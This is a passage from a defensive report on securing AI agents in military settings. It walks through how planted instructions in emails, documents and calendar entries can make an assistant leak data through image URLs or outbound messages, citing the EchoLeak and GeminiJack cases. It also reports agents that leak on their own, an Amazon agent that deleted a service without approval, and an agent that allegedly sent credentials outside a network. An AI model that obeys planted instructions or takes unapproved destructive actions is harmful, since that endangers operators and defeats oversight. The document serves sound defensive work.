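Planted instructions can cause a leak only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has some way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The headquarters assistant has all three, and an attack on it might go as follows:

1. A contractor's email enters the document store. It contains text that human readers can't see but the software can.
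2. A planner asks the assistant to summarise the week's truck deliveries, and the search returns the email.
3. The model treats the hidden text as part of its task and retrieves an operation order, which the planner has permission to read.
4. The assistant sends details of the order to an address given in the hidden text, then shows the planner a normal summary of the deliveries.

The access rules work as designed throughout the attack. The planner is allowed to read the order, and the assistant is allowed to send messages for the planner. The attacker has neither permission but ends up using both.

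Removing any one of the three ingredients stops this leak. If the assistant can't read outside mail, the planted text never reaches the model. If it has no access to operation orders, it has much less to leak. If it can't send anything, the details stay on the planner's screen. This last measure protects confidentiality but not integrity, because the attacker could still corrupt the summary, for example by changing a delivery date.

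An AI assistant can leak information without sending an email. Many programs load a picture from the web as soon as an answer appears on the screen, and the picture's address can carry stolen text to whoever runs the website. Links, calendar invitations and files in shared folders can also carry information out. A list of the assistant's outbound channels should therefore include everything the surrounding software does automatically.

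One planted message can also spread. Help Net Security describes Morris II, an experimental worm whose instructions entered an AI email assistant's document store in a single email. The assistant then copied those instructions into further emails, along with sensitive information. At a headquarters, deleting the original email would not be enough if the assistant had already copied its hidden text into replies and summaries.

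### EchoLeak and GeminiJack

Researchers have shown that this works in widely used commercial products. In June 2025, the Israeli company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing planted instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, the instructions could make Copilot put private information from its context into the address of a picture. The employee's software then requested the picture automatically, so the attacker could get the information without anyone clicking a link.

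Microsoft already had a filter for planted instructions, a rule that removed suspicious links, and a list of sites that pictures could load from. Aim's researchers got past all three. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers.

GeminiJack worked in a similar way in Google's Gemini Enterprise. The attacker planted instructions in a shared document or calendar entry. When an employee's search retrieved that file or entry, the instructions made the system send company data to an outside server. Google responded by separating Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, another Google product. Help Net Security lists the case among proof-of-concept scenarios, not thefts.

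The two cases show that the attack was possible in finished products with security teams behind them, but not that an enemy has used it. A successful theft might leave only a search and a picture request in the logs, so the lack of known victims is limited evidence that no thefts have happened. The headquarters assistant is exposed in the same way Copilot was, because it also searches private documents and incoming mail together.

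### The spread of agents on GenAI.mil

The US military has given its whole workforce tools for building AI agents. In March 2026, Google added Agent Designer to its part of GenAI.mil. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, describes it as a way to build agents for unclassified work using plain language, without programming skills. The Department of War's announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*, adds that the agents can take in various data sources and that users can share their agents with their teams.

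Staff built them quickly. A Pentagon official gave the following figures, up to mid-April, to Breaking Defense for *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026):

- more than 103,000 agents
- more than 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one use of one agent by one person
- about 180,000 sessions a week

That is fewer than two sessions per agent per week, and since some agents are popular, many others must be almost unused. An abandoned agent may still have access to the files its builder gave it. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* gives a more recent count of more than half a million agents. Google sponsored that page and sells the product, so the figure is less independent than the Pentagon's.

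Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said in April that staff were "pressurized to use" the platform. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that he credited the platform with helping a short-handed team write its best report in five years. People under that pressure have little reason to take the time to check which files an agent can read.

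In August, an Army official discussing AI agents meant to defend Army networks warned that vulnerable agents would give adversaries more to attack, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). Network-defense agents would need more access than an agent that drafts award nominations.

Pentagon officials told Breaking Defense that the agents' authorisation for Impact Level 5 shows that the platform meets rigorous security controls and sets clear limits on what agents may do. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, argued that moving slowly is also risky, because adversaries would pull ahead. However, the platform's authorisation is limited evidence that a particular agent is secure, because users choose the agent's data and instructions after the platform has passed review.

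Of the three ingredients, GenAI.mil's agents already have private data, because they handle controlled unclassified information. They may also take in untrusted content. In December 2025, a defense official told DefenseScoop for *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default and that users hadn't been trained to turn this off. The official was worried about accuracy and thought Google had probably chosen the pages with some care, which would make it harder to plant instructions in them. The weakest ingredient is a way to send data out, since GenAI.mil still couldn't work inside an email inbox in September 2026. Inbox access would make the agents more useful, but it would also expose them to outside mail and let them reply to it.

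That month, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, Harper reported.

### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also leak information when nobody is attacking them. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 computer-use agents, which operate programs such as calendars and messaging apps for a user. In each of 117 invented scenarios, the agent received an everyday request, such as sending a colleague the list of office supplies. The user's apps contained some items the agent had to share and others that were unsuitable for that recipient.

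The agents leaked in 67.9 percent of scenarios on average, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. Some avoided leaks partly by refusing to do the work, so Goel and Gurevych also calculated:

leakage when the agent tried the task = share of all runs that leaked ÷ (1 − share refused)

GPT-5.4, for example, refused 41.9 percent of all runs and leaked in 18.8 percent, so it leaked in 32.4 percent of the runs it did not refuse (0.188 ÷ 0.581). The table shows five of the agents.

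| Agent | Shared everything required | Refused | Leaked, all runs | Leaked, runs not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 1.7% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 41.9% | 18.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 64.1% | 2.6% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including the information the recipient needed, but it also did worst at leaving out information the recipient didn't need. A buyer who compared only task completion rates would have chosen it.

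The leaks happened in three kinds of situation: when items unsuitable for sharing sat next to the ones the agent needed, when the request was vague and the agent sent everything it could find, and when the agent sent one recipient something that would have been fine for another. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had to send a woman called Nora the remaining items on a to-do list. It sent all 12, including four that didn't concern her. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague.

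These rates are too high to use as estimates for ordinary work, because the researchers searched automatically for scenarios in which other models leaked. They advise using the results to rank agents. In most of the testing, the agents also worked from a written description of the apps instead of clicking through the screens. When agents operated the apps directly, leakage rose from 14.0 to 42.9 percent for Opus 4.7 and from 54.5 to 80.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6, but the higher figures come from only 14 and 10 completed runs, respectively.

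Goel and Gurevych reduced leaks by giving agents better instructions. They tested three versions on Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which together had leaked in 51.7 percent of the runs they didn't refuse. Telling the agent to read only what the task required cut this to 19.0 percent. A four-point checklist cut it to 15.8 percent, and making the agent first state who the recipient was and what would be appropriate for them cut it to 16.2 percent. The agents also included the required information more often, so the improvement didn't come from sharing less of everything.

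The headquarters assistant's owner could use the third version with little extra effort. Before drafting a message, the assistant would write down, for example, that the recipient is a fuel contractor who needs delivery times but not the reason for them. Ordering a model to keep a particular secret made some leaks worse in Fairoze and colleagues' tests, but this note specifies what to include without singling out a secret to avoid.

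### Telling carelessness from attack

Agents leak so often without being attacked that a leak is poor evidence of an attack. Suppose the headquarters assistant sends 10,000 messages a week, and 1 percent of them, or 100, accidentally include something the recipient shouldn't see. If an attacker causes one more leak, an investigator who picks a leak at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding the attack. Instructions that cut accidental leaks by two-thirds would raise that chance to about 3 percent.

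The destination of the leaked information is a better clue to whether the agent was attacked or just careless. A careless agent usually sends too much to the person the user named, whereas an attacker needs the information to go somewhere they can read it. This clue fails when the attacker is also the intended recipient. If a contractor planted instructions in an email and the agent's reply included too much information, the leak would look like an accident.

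The investigator can also repeat the request on a test copy of the assistant, with and without the suspicious document. A language model's output varies from run to run, so one repetition proves little. If the operation order leaks in nine of ten runs with the contractor's email and one of ten without it, the email is almost certainly contributing. The investigator would still need to read the email, because an innocent document can also prompt an agent to share too much. The investigator can run this test only if the owner has saved everything that was in the model's context.

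An incident reported in October 2026 shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that a contractor working for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), the contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers. The agent then appears to have sent those credentials and a map of the network to an outside website. Constantin's *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (2026) reports that the agent ran on the network for two months.

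Citing WIRED, the Chinese news site Ifeng reports in *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026) that NIST had already flagged the outside service as high risk because a flaw could let attackers inject instructions into programming agents and steal credentials. The agent may have sent the data as a routine part of using the service or because someone had planted instructions. Nothing in the reporting shows that an attacker was involved or that anyone broke into classified systems. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and the Pentagon declined to comment on its systems.

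### Filters and repeated attempts

The most obvious protection is a filter that looks for planted instructions before the model reads a document. As with filters on a model's answers, an attacker can keep trying. If the filter stops 99 percent of attempts and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The table gives the same calculation for other filters and numbers of attempts.

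| Share of attacks stopped | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds to 1 percent, the filter has to have a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each one. It also has to raise few enough false alarms that staff leave it on.

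Real attempts aren't independent, and 100 copies of an email that the filter recognises are no better than one. Anthropic's November 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same effect when the model itself resists the attack. In a set of strong attacks, the attacker succeeded about 5 percent of the time with one attempt, about a third of the time with 10, and about 63 percent of the time with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded over 99 percent of the time with 100. Some of the attacker's targets were evidently much harder than others.

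Developers have since released several generations of models, which may do better. An owner should ask the supplier for figures on the exact version it will install, and for the number of attempts the testers allowed. The number of attempts matters because a supplier who reports only single attempts could describe Opus 4.5 as 95 percent resistant.

Filters are still useful when combined with other protections. If 1 percent of planted emails get past the filter and the model follows the instructions in 5 percent of those, each email has a 0.05 percent chance of working. The chance of at least one success in 100 emails falls from 63 percent with the filter alone to about 5 percent. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the two protections fail independently, while an instruction that looks like ordinary office work may get past both.

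A filter can also check what the agent is about to send. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove unsuitable material from the agents' drafts. Leaks fell from 37.7 to 10.2 percent of all runs, but the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63.3 to 22.5 percent. The filter removed too much because it didn't have the context of the task. With such a filter, the headquarters assistant could send a convoy order without the destination.

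### Separating the planner from the reader

Instead of trying to recognise every planted instruction, developers can design the agent so that untrusted text has no control over its actions. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, uses two language models and a piece of ordinary software. Suppose an officer asks for the delivery dates in a contractor's email and wants them sent to the transport office:

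1. The planning model sees the officer's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the dates and sends them to the transport office.
2. The reading model sees the email and extracts the dates. It can't send messages, open files or change the program.
3. The ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of information came from and checks the owner's rules before every action.

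A planted instruction can still make the reading model return a false date, but it can't make the assistant search for an operation order or write to a new address, because the planning model fixed what to search for and which addresses to write to before either model read the email. The protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack, so sending 100 emails gives the attacker no advantage over sending one.

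On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for a headquarters, although a headquarters' tasks may be harder to plan in advance.

The design has difficulty with requests such as "do whatever the annex requires", where the plan depends on a document that the planning model is not allowed to read. An officer could approve each step taken from the annex, but that brings back much of the work the agent was supposed to save. Someone also has to write the rules, and if those rules allow replies to any address mentioned in an email, an attacker can supply an address as data without planting an instruction.

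### Permissions, approval and outbound channels

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces what an attacker can gain if the agent follows planted instructions. The headquarters could use one agent to read outside mail, without access to operation orders, and another to work on the orders, without access to outside mail. If one agent has to do both, the software could block it from sending messages as soon as it opens an email from outside. The officer would then have to send the result personally.

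Some military tools already offer limits of this kind. The Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, which lets users restrict which Army data a commercial model can reach, according to Defense News. Caspi compares an attack on an organisation that uses Ask Sage to an insider locked in one room. The comparison holds only if users set tight restrictions, because an agent that can read everything its owner can read could leak any of it.

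Human approval works best when limited to a few important actions. If each of the 180,000 weekly sessions on GenAI.mil asked for one approval and each took 30 seconds to check properly, the checking would take 1,500 hours a week. People who see many requests soon approve them without reading them. The owner should therefore require approval for sending anything outside the headquarters, deleting files and running code, and let the agent search and summarise without approval.

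The officer also needs to see the real recipient and the full message rather than a summary written by the agent, because planted instructions can affect the summary too. Approval also guards against mistakes that no attacker caused. Breaking Defense cites a reported case in which an Amazon agent called Kiro deleted a software service instead of upgrading it, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage.

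Blocking outbound channels gives the firmest protection against theft by an outsider, because ordinary software can enforce it whatever the model produces. The owner can display links as plain text, stop pictures from loading automatically and allow messages only to approved addresses. The owner also needs to check that an attacker can't read what arrives at each approved address. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which instructions hidden on a web page made a programming assistant send code and access keys to an outside address, on a service that the assistant's default settings already allowed.

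The headquarters assistant's owner should start by restricting its outbound channels and permissions, since this limits the damage from careless leaks as well as planted instructions. A design like CaMeL is worth the extra work for agents that must read outside mail and act on it. Filters can then reduce the number of attacks that reach these protections.

### What an isolated network prevents

Military networks for secret information are separate from the internet, which blocks the route that EchoLeak and GeminiJack used to send data out. An assistant on such a network can't load a picture from an attacker's website or email an outside address, and the attacker can't message it directly. This protection will matter more as agents spread. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Google's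 agents will move to classified and top secret networks after the unclassified ones.

Planted instructions can still reach an isolated network, because its users need material from outside. Staff bring in contractors' manuals, allied reports and captured documents, and any instructions planted in them come in too unless something removes them. Software can also carry planted instructions. In July 2025, an update to Amazon's programming assistant contained an instruction to delete files and cloud data. Amazon issued a fix within two days, but a fix may take much longer to reach a network that is updated by hand.

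Ifeng reports that experts who discussed the Accenture case worry about code that the military tests on its unclassified network before moving it to isolated ones. Someone with stolen credentials could add a backdoor during testing. There is no evidence that this happened, but a leak from an unclassified agent could in this way help an attacker reach a classified system that has no internet connection.

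Isolation also doesn't prevent leaks between people on the same network. Suppose the logistics officer, who isn't allowed to read the compartment about the port, plants instructions in a supply report. A planner with access to the compartment later asks the assistant about supplies. The assistant reads the report, uses the planner's permissions to retrieve the restricted document, and adds the reason for the closure to a shared calendar that the logistics officer can open. All three ingredients are present inside the network, and no information leaves it. The same leak could happen by accident if the planner asked the assistant to put the week's main events in the calendar.

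To prevent both versions, the software can keep a record of every compartment whose documents have entered the conversation. It then blocks the assistant from writing anywhere that is readable by people who lack access to even one of those compartments. Once the assistant has opened the document about the port, it can't add anything to the shared calendar, even a lunch appointment, until the planner starts a new conversation. Planners will find this annoying, and the owner should expect requests for exceptions. For each exception, someone with access to the compartment should have to read the exact text before it goes out.

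## Approving a system, monitoring it and responding to a leak

Some risk remains however carefully the owner protects the headquarters assistant, and someone has to accept that risk before the assistant goes into service. In the US military, that person is the authorising official, who can approve a system, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

### How evidence becomes a decision

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) describes the usual route to approval:

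1. The owner identifies what information the system will hold and how much harm its loss, corruption or unavailability would do.
2. The developers test the model and collect evidence about it, including its origin, its training, its software components and the results of security scans.
3. The owner adds this evidence to the file for the computers and software that host the model. The host needs an authorisation, but the model doesn't need a separate one.
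4. A security assessor reviews the file.
5. The authorising official decides. If the official accepts a weakness that nobody has fixed, the owner records it in a plan and tracks it until someone does.

There is no pass mark for approving a model. The department acknowledges that no single set of criteria suits every model, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. Authorising officials aren't responsible for how well a model performs, although performance figures should inform their decisions. An official could therefore approve a well-protected drone computer without asking whether a painted roof fools the computer's vehicle recogniser. The recogniser's owner should put the results of deception tests in the file and ask the official to address them explicitly.

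Updates are another weak point, because adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation unless the official decides that the risk has changed. But models can change a great deal between versions, as Claude Opus's refusals did in the Vals AI study. The owner should assume that a new version changes the risk until someone has repeated the tests.

### What red-teaming can and cannot show

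Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. One successful attack proves that a leak is possible and often points to a fix, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that the system won't leak.

Suppose a red team uses the logistics officer's account to make 300 independent attempts to extract a restricted document, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate that the test can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

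(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The assistant could therefore still leak in about 1 percent of such attempts. For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The table shows the results for an assistant that receives 10,000 similar requests a week.

| Tests without a leak | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible leaks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
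| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

Showing that the assistant leaks less than once a year at this volume would take almost 1.6 million tests without a leak. A protection that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour is easier to check. If ordinary software keeps the document out of the search results, engineers can inspect the access rules directly.

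The tests also have to be independent. If the team tries 30 wordings of each of ten ideas, and the model responds the same way to every wording of an idea, the team has effectively run only ten tests. The limit is then about 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

The calculation covers only the kinds of attack that the team tried. If nobody tested whether the assistant could send data out in an image's web address, as in EchoLeak, the 300 clean results provide no evidence about that route. Ahmed and colleagues got past one model's refusals only after more than 5,000 varied requests, so a team that stopped at 300 would also have missed that weakness.

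A useful red-team report gives the number of attempts, the kinds of attack, what access the testers had and the exact model version. It should also state what the testers were not allowed to do. For example, an enemy can break into a contractor's email, but a red team may not have permission to.

Faster approvals leave less time for testing. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, discusses Congress's security requirements alongside a January 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The memorandum requires "30-day AI Model Parity", meaning that new commercial models must enter service within 30 days of their public release. If four testers each devise 20 new attacks a day, they need about four days for 300 attacks and 38 for 3,000. The next model could arrive before they finish the larger test. Automated tools can produce attacks much faster,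 but they mostly vary ideas that people have already had.

### What is public about ChatGPT's testing

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, almost seven months before the launch. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the company promised to keep the military's data inside the government environment and not use it to train public models.

A former defence official told Tucker that preparing a model for the platform is "arduous". DISA builds the environment, while the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. The official had worked on such tests but was describing the general process, not ChatGPT's results.

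The Department of War's launch announcement gives no test results, so the public can't tell how many attacks the testers tried, whether they planted instructions in documents, or what they found. The department has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. ChatGPT's accreditation at Impact Level 5 authorises the environment that stores and processes the data, as Vincent explains, but it doesn't measure how often the model leaks.

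Pentagon organisations can share their security evidence to avoid repeating tests, a practice called reciprocity. A unit that wants to connect its own documents to ChatGPT should ask for the test record and check that the tests covered its planned use. Tests of a chatbot that only drafts text are weak evidence that an agent that searches files and sends messages is secure.

### Organising threats and controls

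MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as gaining access or taking data out, and links them to countermeasures and past cases. An owner can use NIST's scheme to name an attack, and ATLAS to follow an intruder's progress and look for places to stop it.

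The Department of Defense's guide relies heavily on ATLAS and links threats to security controls from a standard government list. The table shows how the owners of the two example systems could use a few ATLAS entries. Its last two columns apply protections and tests from earlier sections.

| ATLAS technique | Example | Protection | Evidence for the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | A thief queries the recogniser to copy it | Vetted accounts and query limits | Accuracy of a copy made within the limits |
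| LLM Prompt Injection | A contractor's email contains hidden instructions | Approved addresses and narrow permissions | Success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| LLM Data Leakage | An answer reveals why the port will close | Retrieval filtered by clearance | Results from accounts without access |
| Poison Training Data | Striped trucks teach the recogniser a false rule | Data provenance | Changes when developers leave out one source |
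| Evade AI Model | A painted roof hides a launcher | Several sensors and random checks | Missed launchers at each height |

RAND's AI security guide is more useful for deciding which threats to address first. Each entry describes an attack and the attacker's motives, and grades the attack's difficulty and consequences. For attacks that reveal users' inputs, for example, the motives include surveillance, data theft and impersonation. The consequences are mostly civilian, such as exposed health records, lost competitive advantage and damage to a company's reputation. A military owner would need to regrade them, because leaking a convoy route can get people killed even if it breaks no privacy law.

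Both catalogues contain only attacks that someone has already described. They are also organised around attackers, so an owner who treats them as complete could overlook an agent that accidentally sends a colleague too much information.

### US rules that bind

A standing Pentagon instruction on risk management requires a current authorisation for every system, as well as monitoring. An official may accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored, but must justify the decision in writing. The 2025 AI guide is advice on how to meet these requirements. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in use, but organisations should use it in their annual reviews. Systems for Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of intelligence, remain under existing Pentagon and intelligence policies.

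The Department of War has since announced a five-phase process for managing cybersecurity risk in all its systems, with an emphasis on automation, continuous monitoring, reuse of earlier assessments and tests based on real threats. A system's owner should therefore ask the authorising official which process now applies.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, added duties specific to AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt an AI security policy that covers threats including data leakage, prompt injection and model extraction. It also required the department to report to Congress by 31 August on its current practices and their gaps. About three weeks before that deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted that the report was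 still due. The law doesn't require the department to publish the policy or the report.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) extends the duties to contractors. Congress ordered a security framework to protect AI systems, including their parameters and training data, from theft, tampering, poisoned data and insider threats. The requirements will bind contractors only after the Pentagon amends its procurement rules or takes similar action. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing programmes such as the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, but the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that certification in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against any slowdown in AI development.

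A third provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires the department to have a standard way of assessing its AI models by 1 June 2027, and then to assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions. GenAI.mil easily passes that threshold, but an assistant for 400 officers at one headquarters doesn't, however secret its documents are. Its owner would decide whether to arrange an equally thorough assessment.

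According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the department can't eliminate certain red teams without first giving Congress a certification. Authorising officials must also meet deadlines when they review cloud services. These deadlines reduce unnecessary delay, but they make it more important to start red-teaming before the file reaches the official.

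The next act, for fiscal 2027, isn't law yet, but the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot of automated tools that secure the data in AI systems. An earlier draft, summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would also have created a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which would have let one unit learn from another's leak.

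### Guidance that advises

In May 2025, the NSA and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published an information sheet on AI data security. They recommend recording where data came from, using digital signatures to detect changes, encrypting stored data and controlling access to it. A signature would reveal that a training file had been swapped, but not that its data was bad from the start.

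On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents, issued jointly with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Their main recommendation, as quoted by TinyFish, is to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

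The Pentagon's practice is hard to reconcile with this advice, because its staff have built many agents on GenAI.mil, which handles information that is sensitive by definition. The NSA is part of the same department, but the joint guidance doesn't override an authorising official's decision. An official who approves an agent for sensitive work should at least record why the case justifies departing from the advice.

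AI companies' cooperation is also voluntary under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets out the president's policy on AI in national security. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon and other agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies, and that these partnerships could include joint red-team exercises. Such exercises could give military testers the supplier's knowledge of a model's weaknesses.

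### NATO and UK practice

The UK Ministry of Defence separates rules from advice in its policy documents, and the first part of JSP 936, its 2024 policy on dependable AI, is mandatory for the ministry's organisations. Since 2023, the ministry has replaced one-off security accreditation with Secure by Design, under which the senior official responsible for a programme stays accountable for its cyber risk throughout its life. That official has the authority to fix problems but also an interest in keeping the programme on schedule, which makes an independent red team especially valuable. The UK government's broader code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, is voluntary.

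In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for responsible military use of AI, including reliability and traceability. Member states apply them through their own approval systems. The rules for NATO classified information are stricter, and any system that handles it needs security accreditation. If the headquarters assistant retrieves NATO documents, national approval alone may not be enough.

### What to log

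Approval is based on tests done before real users and enemies interacted with the system, so the owner has to keep monitoring it. Monitoring can reveal unusual behaviour, suspicious queries and attempts to influence the model with large amounts of meaningless data. The table lists the most useful records for the headquarters assistant.

| Record | Use after a leak |
|---|---|
| User, time and permissions | Check whether the user could have opened the documents directly |
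| Model version and standing instructions | Repeat the request on a test copy |
| Number and marking of each retrieved document | Set an upper limit on what leaked from the store |
| Full context and answer | Look for planted instructions and copied secrets |
| Each action and its destination | Find out where the information went |

For the recogniser, the equivalent records are the camera frames, labels, scores, model version and any cases where an operator overruled a label. The drone should send these to base and keep as little as possible on board, in case an enemy captures it.

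The logs soon become one of the most sensitive data stores in the headquarters. At 10,000 requests a week, six months of logs contain about 260,000 exchanges, including officers' questions and material from every compartment. A security analyst who can read all of them has wider access than almost any planner.

The owner can reduce this risk by dividing the log. The general log would contain only user names, document numbers, times and destinations, while the full text would be kept in separate encrypted files with a different key for each compartment. The analyst could then see that document 4172 went to an unusual address and ask someone with the right access to read the text. The general log would still need protection, because a sudden rise in requests for bridge documents can reveal a plan.

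Deleting the full text early also limits what a thief can take, but it can ruin an investigation. If the owner keeps the text for 30 days and discovers a leak 90 days after it happened, nobody can reconstruct what the model read. One compromise is to keep the full text longest for conversations that included outside documents or led to messages being sent outside the headquarters.

An attacker can also target the monitoring. The Department of Defense warns that hostile queries can raise its cost. If analysts can review 400 alarms a day and an attacker triggers 4,000, they can review only 10 percent of them that day. Grouping similar alarms and limiting each account's queries would help.

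A decoy document produces fewer false alarms. The owner can put an invented operation order containing a unique codeword in the store and raise an alarm if that codeword leaves the headquarters. The order should have a past date so that nobody acts on it. An alarm would be strong evidence of a leak, but the absence of one would prove little, because an attacker may have taken other documents.

### The first hours after a leak

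Suppose an alarm shows that the headquarters assistant has sent details of the river crossing to an outside address, and the crossing is three days away. Security staff should first cut access by blocking the assistant's outbound channels, suspending the affected account and cancelling any passwords or keys the assistant could use. They should disconnect the system without wiping it, since its memory and logs may contain the only evidence of how the attack worked. Officers also need another way to find their documents, or they will press for the assistant's return before it is safe.

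Investigators next need to establish what the attacker could have learned. The safest approach is to start with everything in the context of the affected conversation and then narrow the list. If the assistant read 12 documents and the intercepted message quotes two, the other ten stay on the list until investigators can confirm from the logs that nothing else went out. The search should go back to the day the planted email entered the store. If the assistant retrieved that email in 25 conversations over the previous 40 days, investigators need to check all 25. They also need to tell the owners of the exposed documents, including any allies, because those owners are best placed to judge the damage.

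If the investigation will take two weeks, the commander can't wait for it to finish and has to decide about the crossing on the assumption that the enemy has read the order. Moving the crossing protects the troops, but a sudden change may confirm to the enemy that the stolen order was genuine. To avoid this, the commander might leave visible preparations at the old site and cross elsewhere.

Leaks about equipment and leaks about people call for different responses. If an enemy captures a drone and can read its recognition model, operators should stop trusting the label "truck" for vehicles that could be disguised launchers, and the drone's owner should prepare a new model. If the recogniser has revealed that someone photographed a launcher inside a maintenance shed, protecting the photographer is more urgent than replacing the model.

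Before the assistant returns to service, the red team should repeat the original attack and try variations of it. The authorising official should then decide again whether to approve the assistant, because the leak has disproved at least one assumption behind the first approval.

### Why deleting the source file does not remove the secret

If the secret was only in the document store, the owner can delete or restrict the file, then remove its copies from the search index, saved conversations and logs. A secret that the model learned in training is much harder to remove. In a simple form of training, each example changes the parameters, θ, as follows:

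new θ = old θ − η × g(old θ)

Here, g is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss on that example, and η sets the step size. One secret document can slightly change millions of parameters. Every later step starts from the changed values, so the document also influences what the model learns from other documents. Subtracting the original step wouldn't undo those later effects, and no group of parameters contains only the secret.

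The most reliable remedy is to retrain from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the secret. If the secret entered during fine-tuning, the developers can return to the general model and repeat only the fine-tuning. If it entered during the original training, they may have to repeat months of work. Owners should therefore save a copy each time before training on new secret material and record which documents were used to train each version.

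Developers can also design a system so that training data is easier to remove later. In a 2019 paper, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. With ten parts, removing one photograph means retraining only one model. But ten photographs from the same source, scattered at random, would affect six or seven of the ten models on average, so the owner should keep each source's photographs in the same part. If each compartment has its own adapter, the owner can likewise delete that adapter without changing the general model.

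### Tests of machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model without fully retraining it. A common approach is to train the model further so that it performs badly on the unwanted material but well on everything else. The model may then stop producing the secret even though its parameters still contain much of it.

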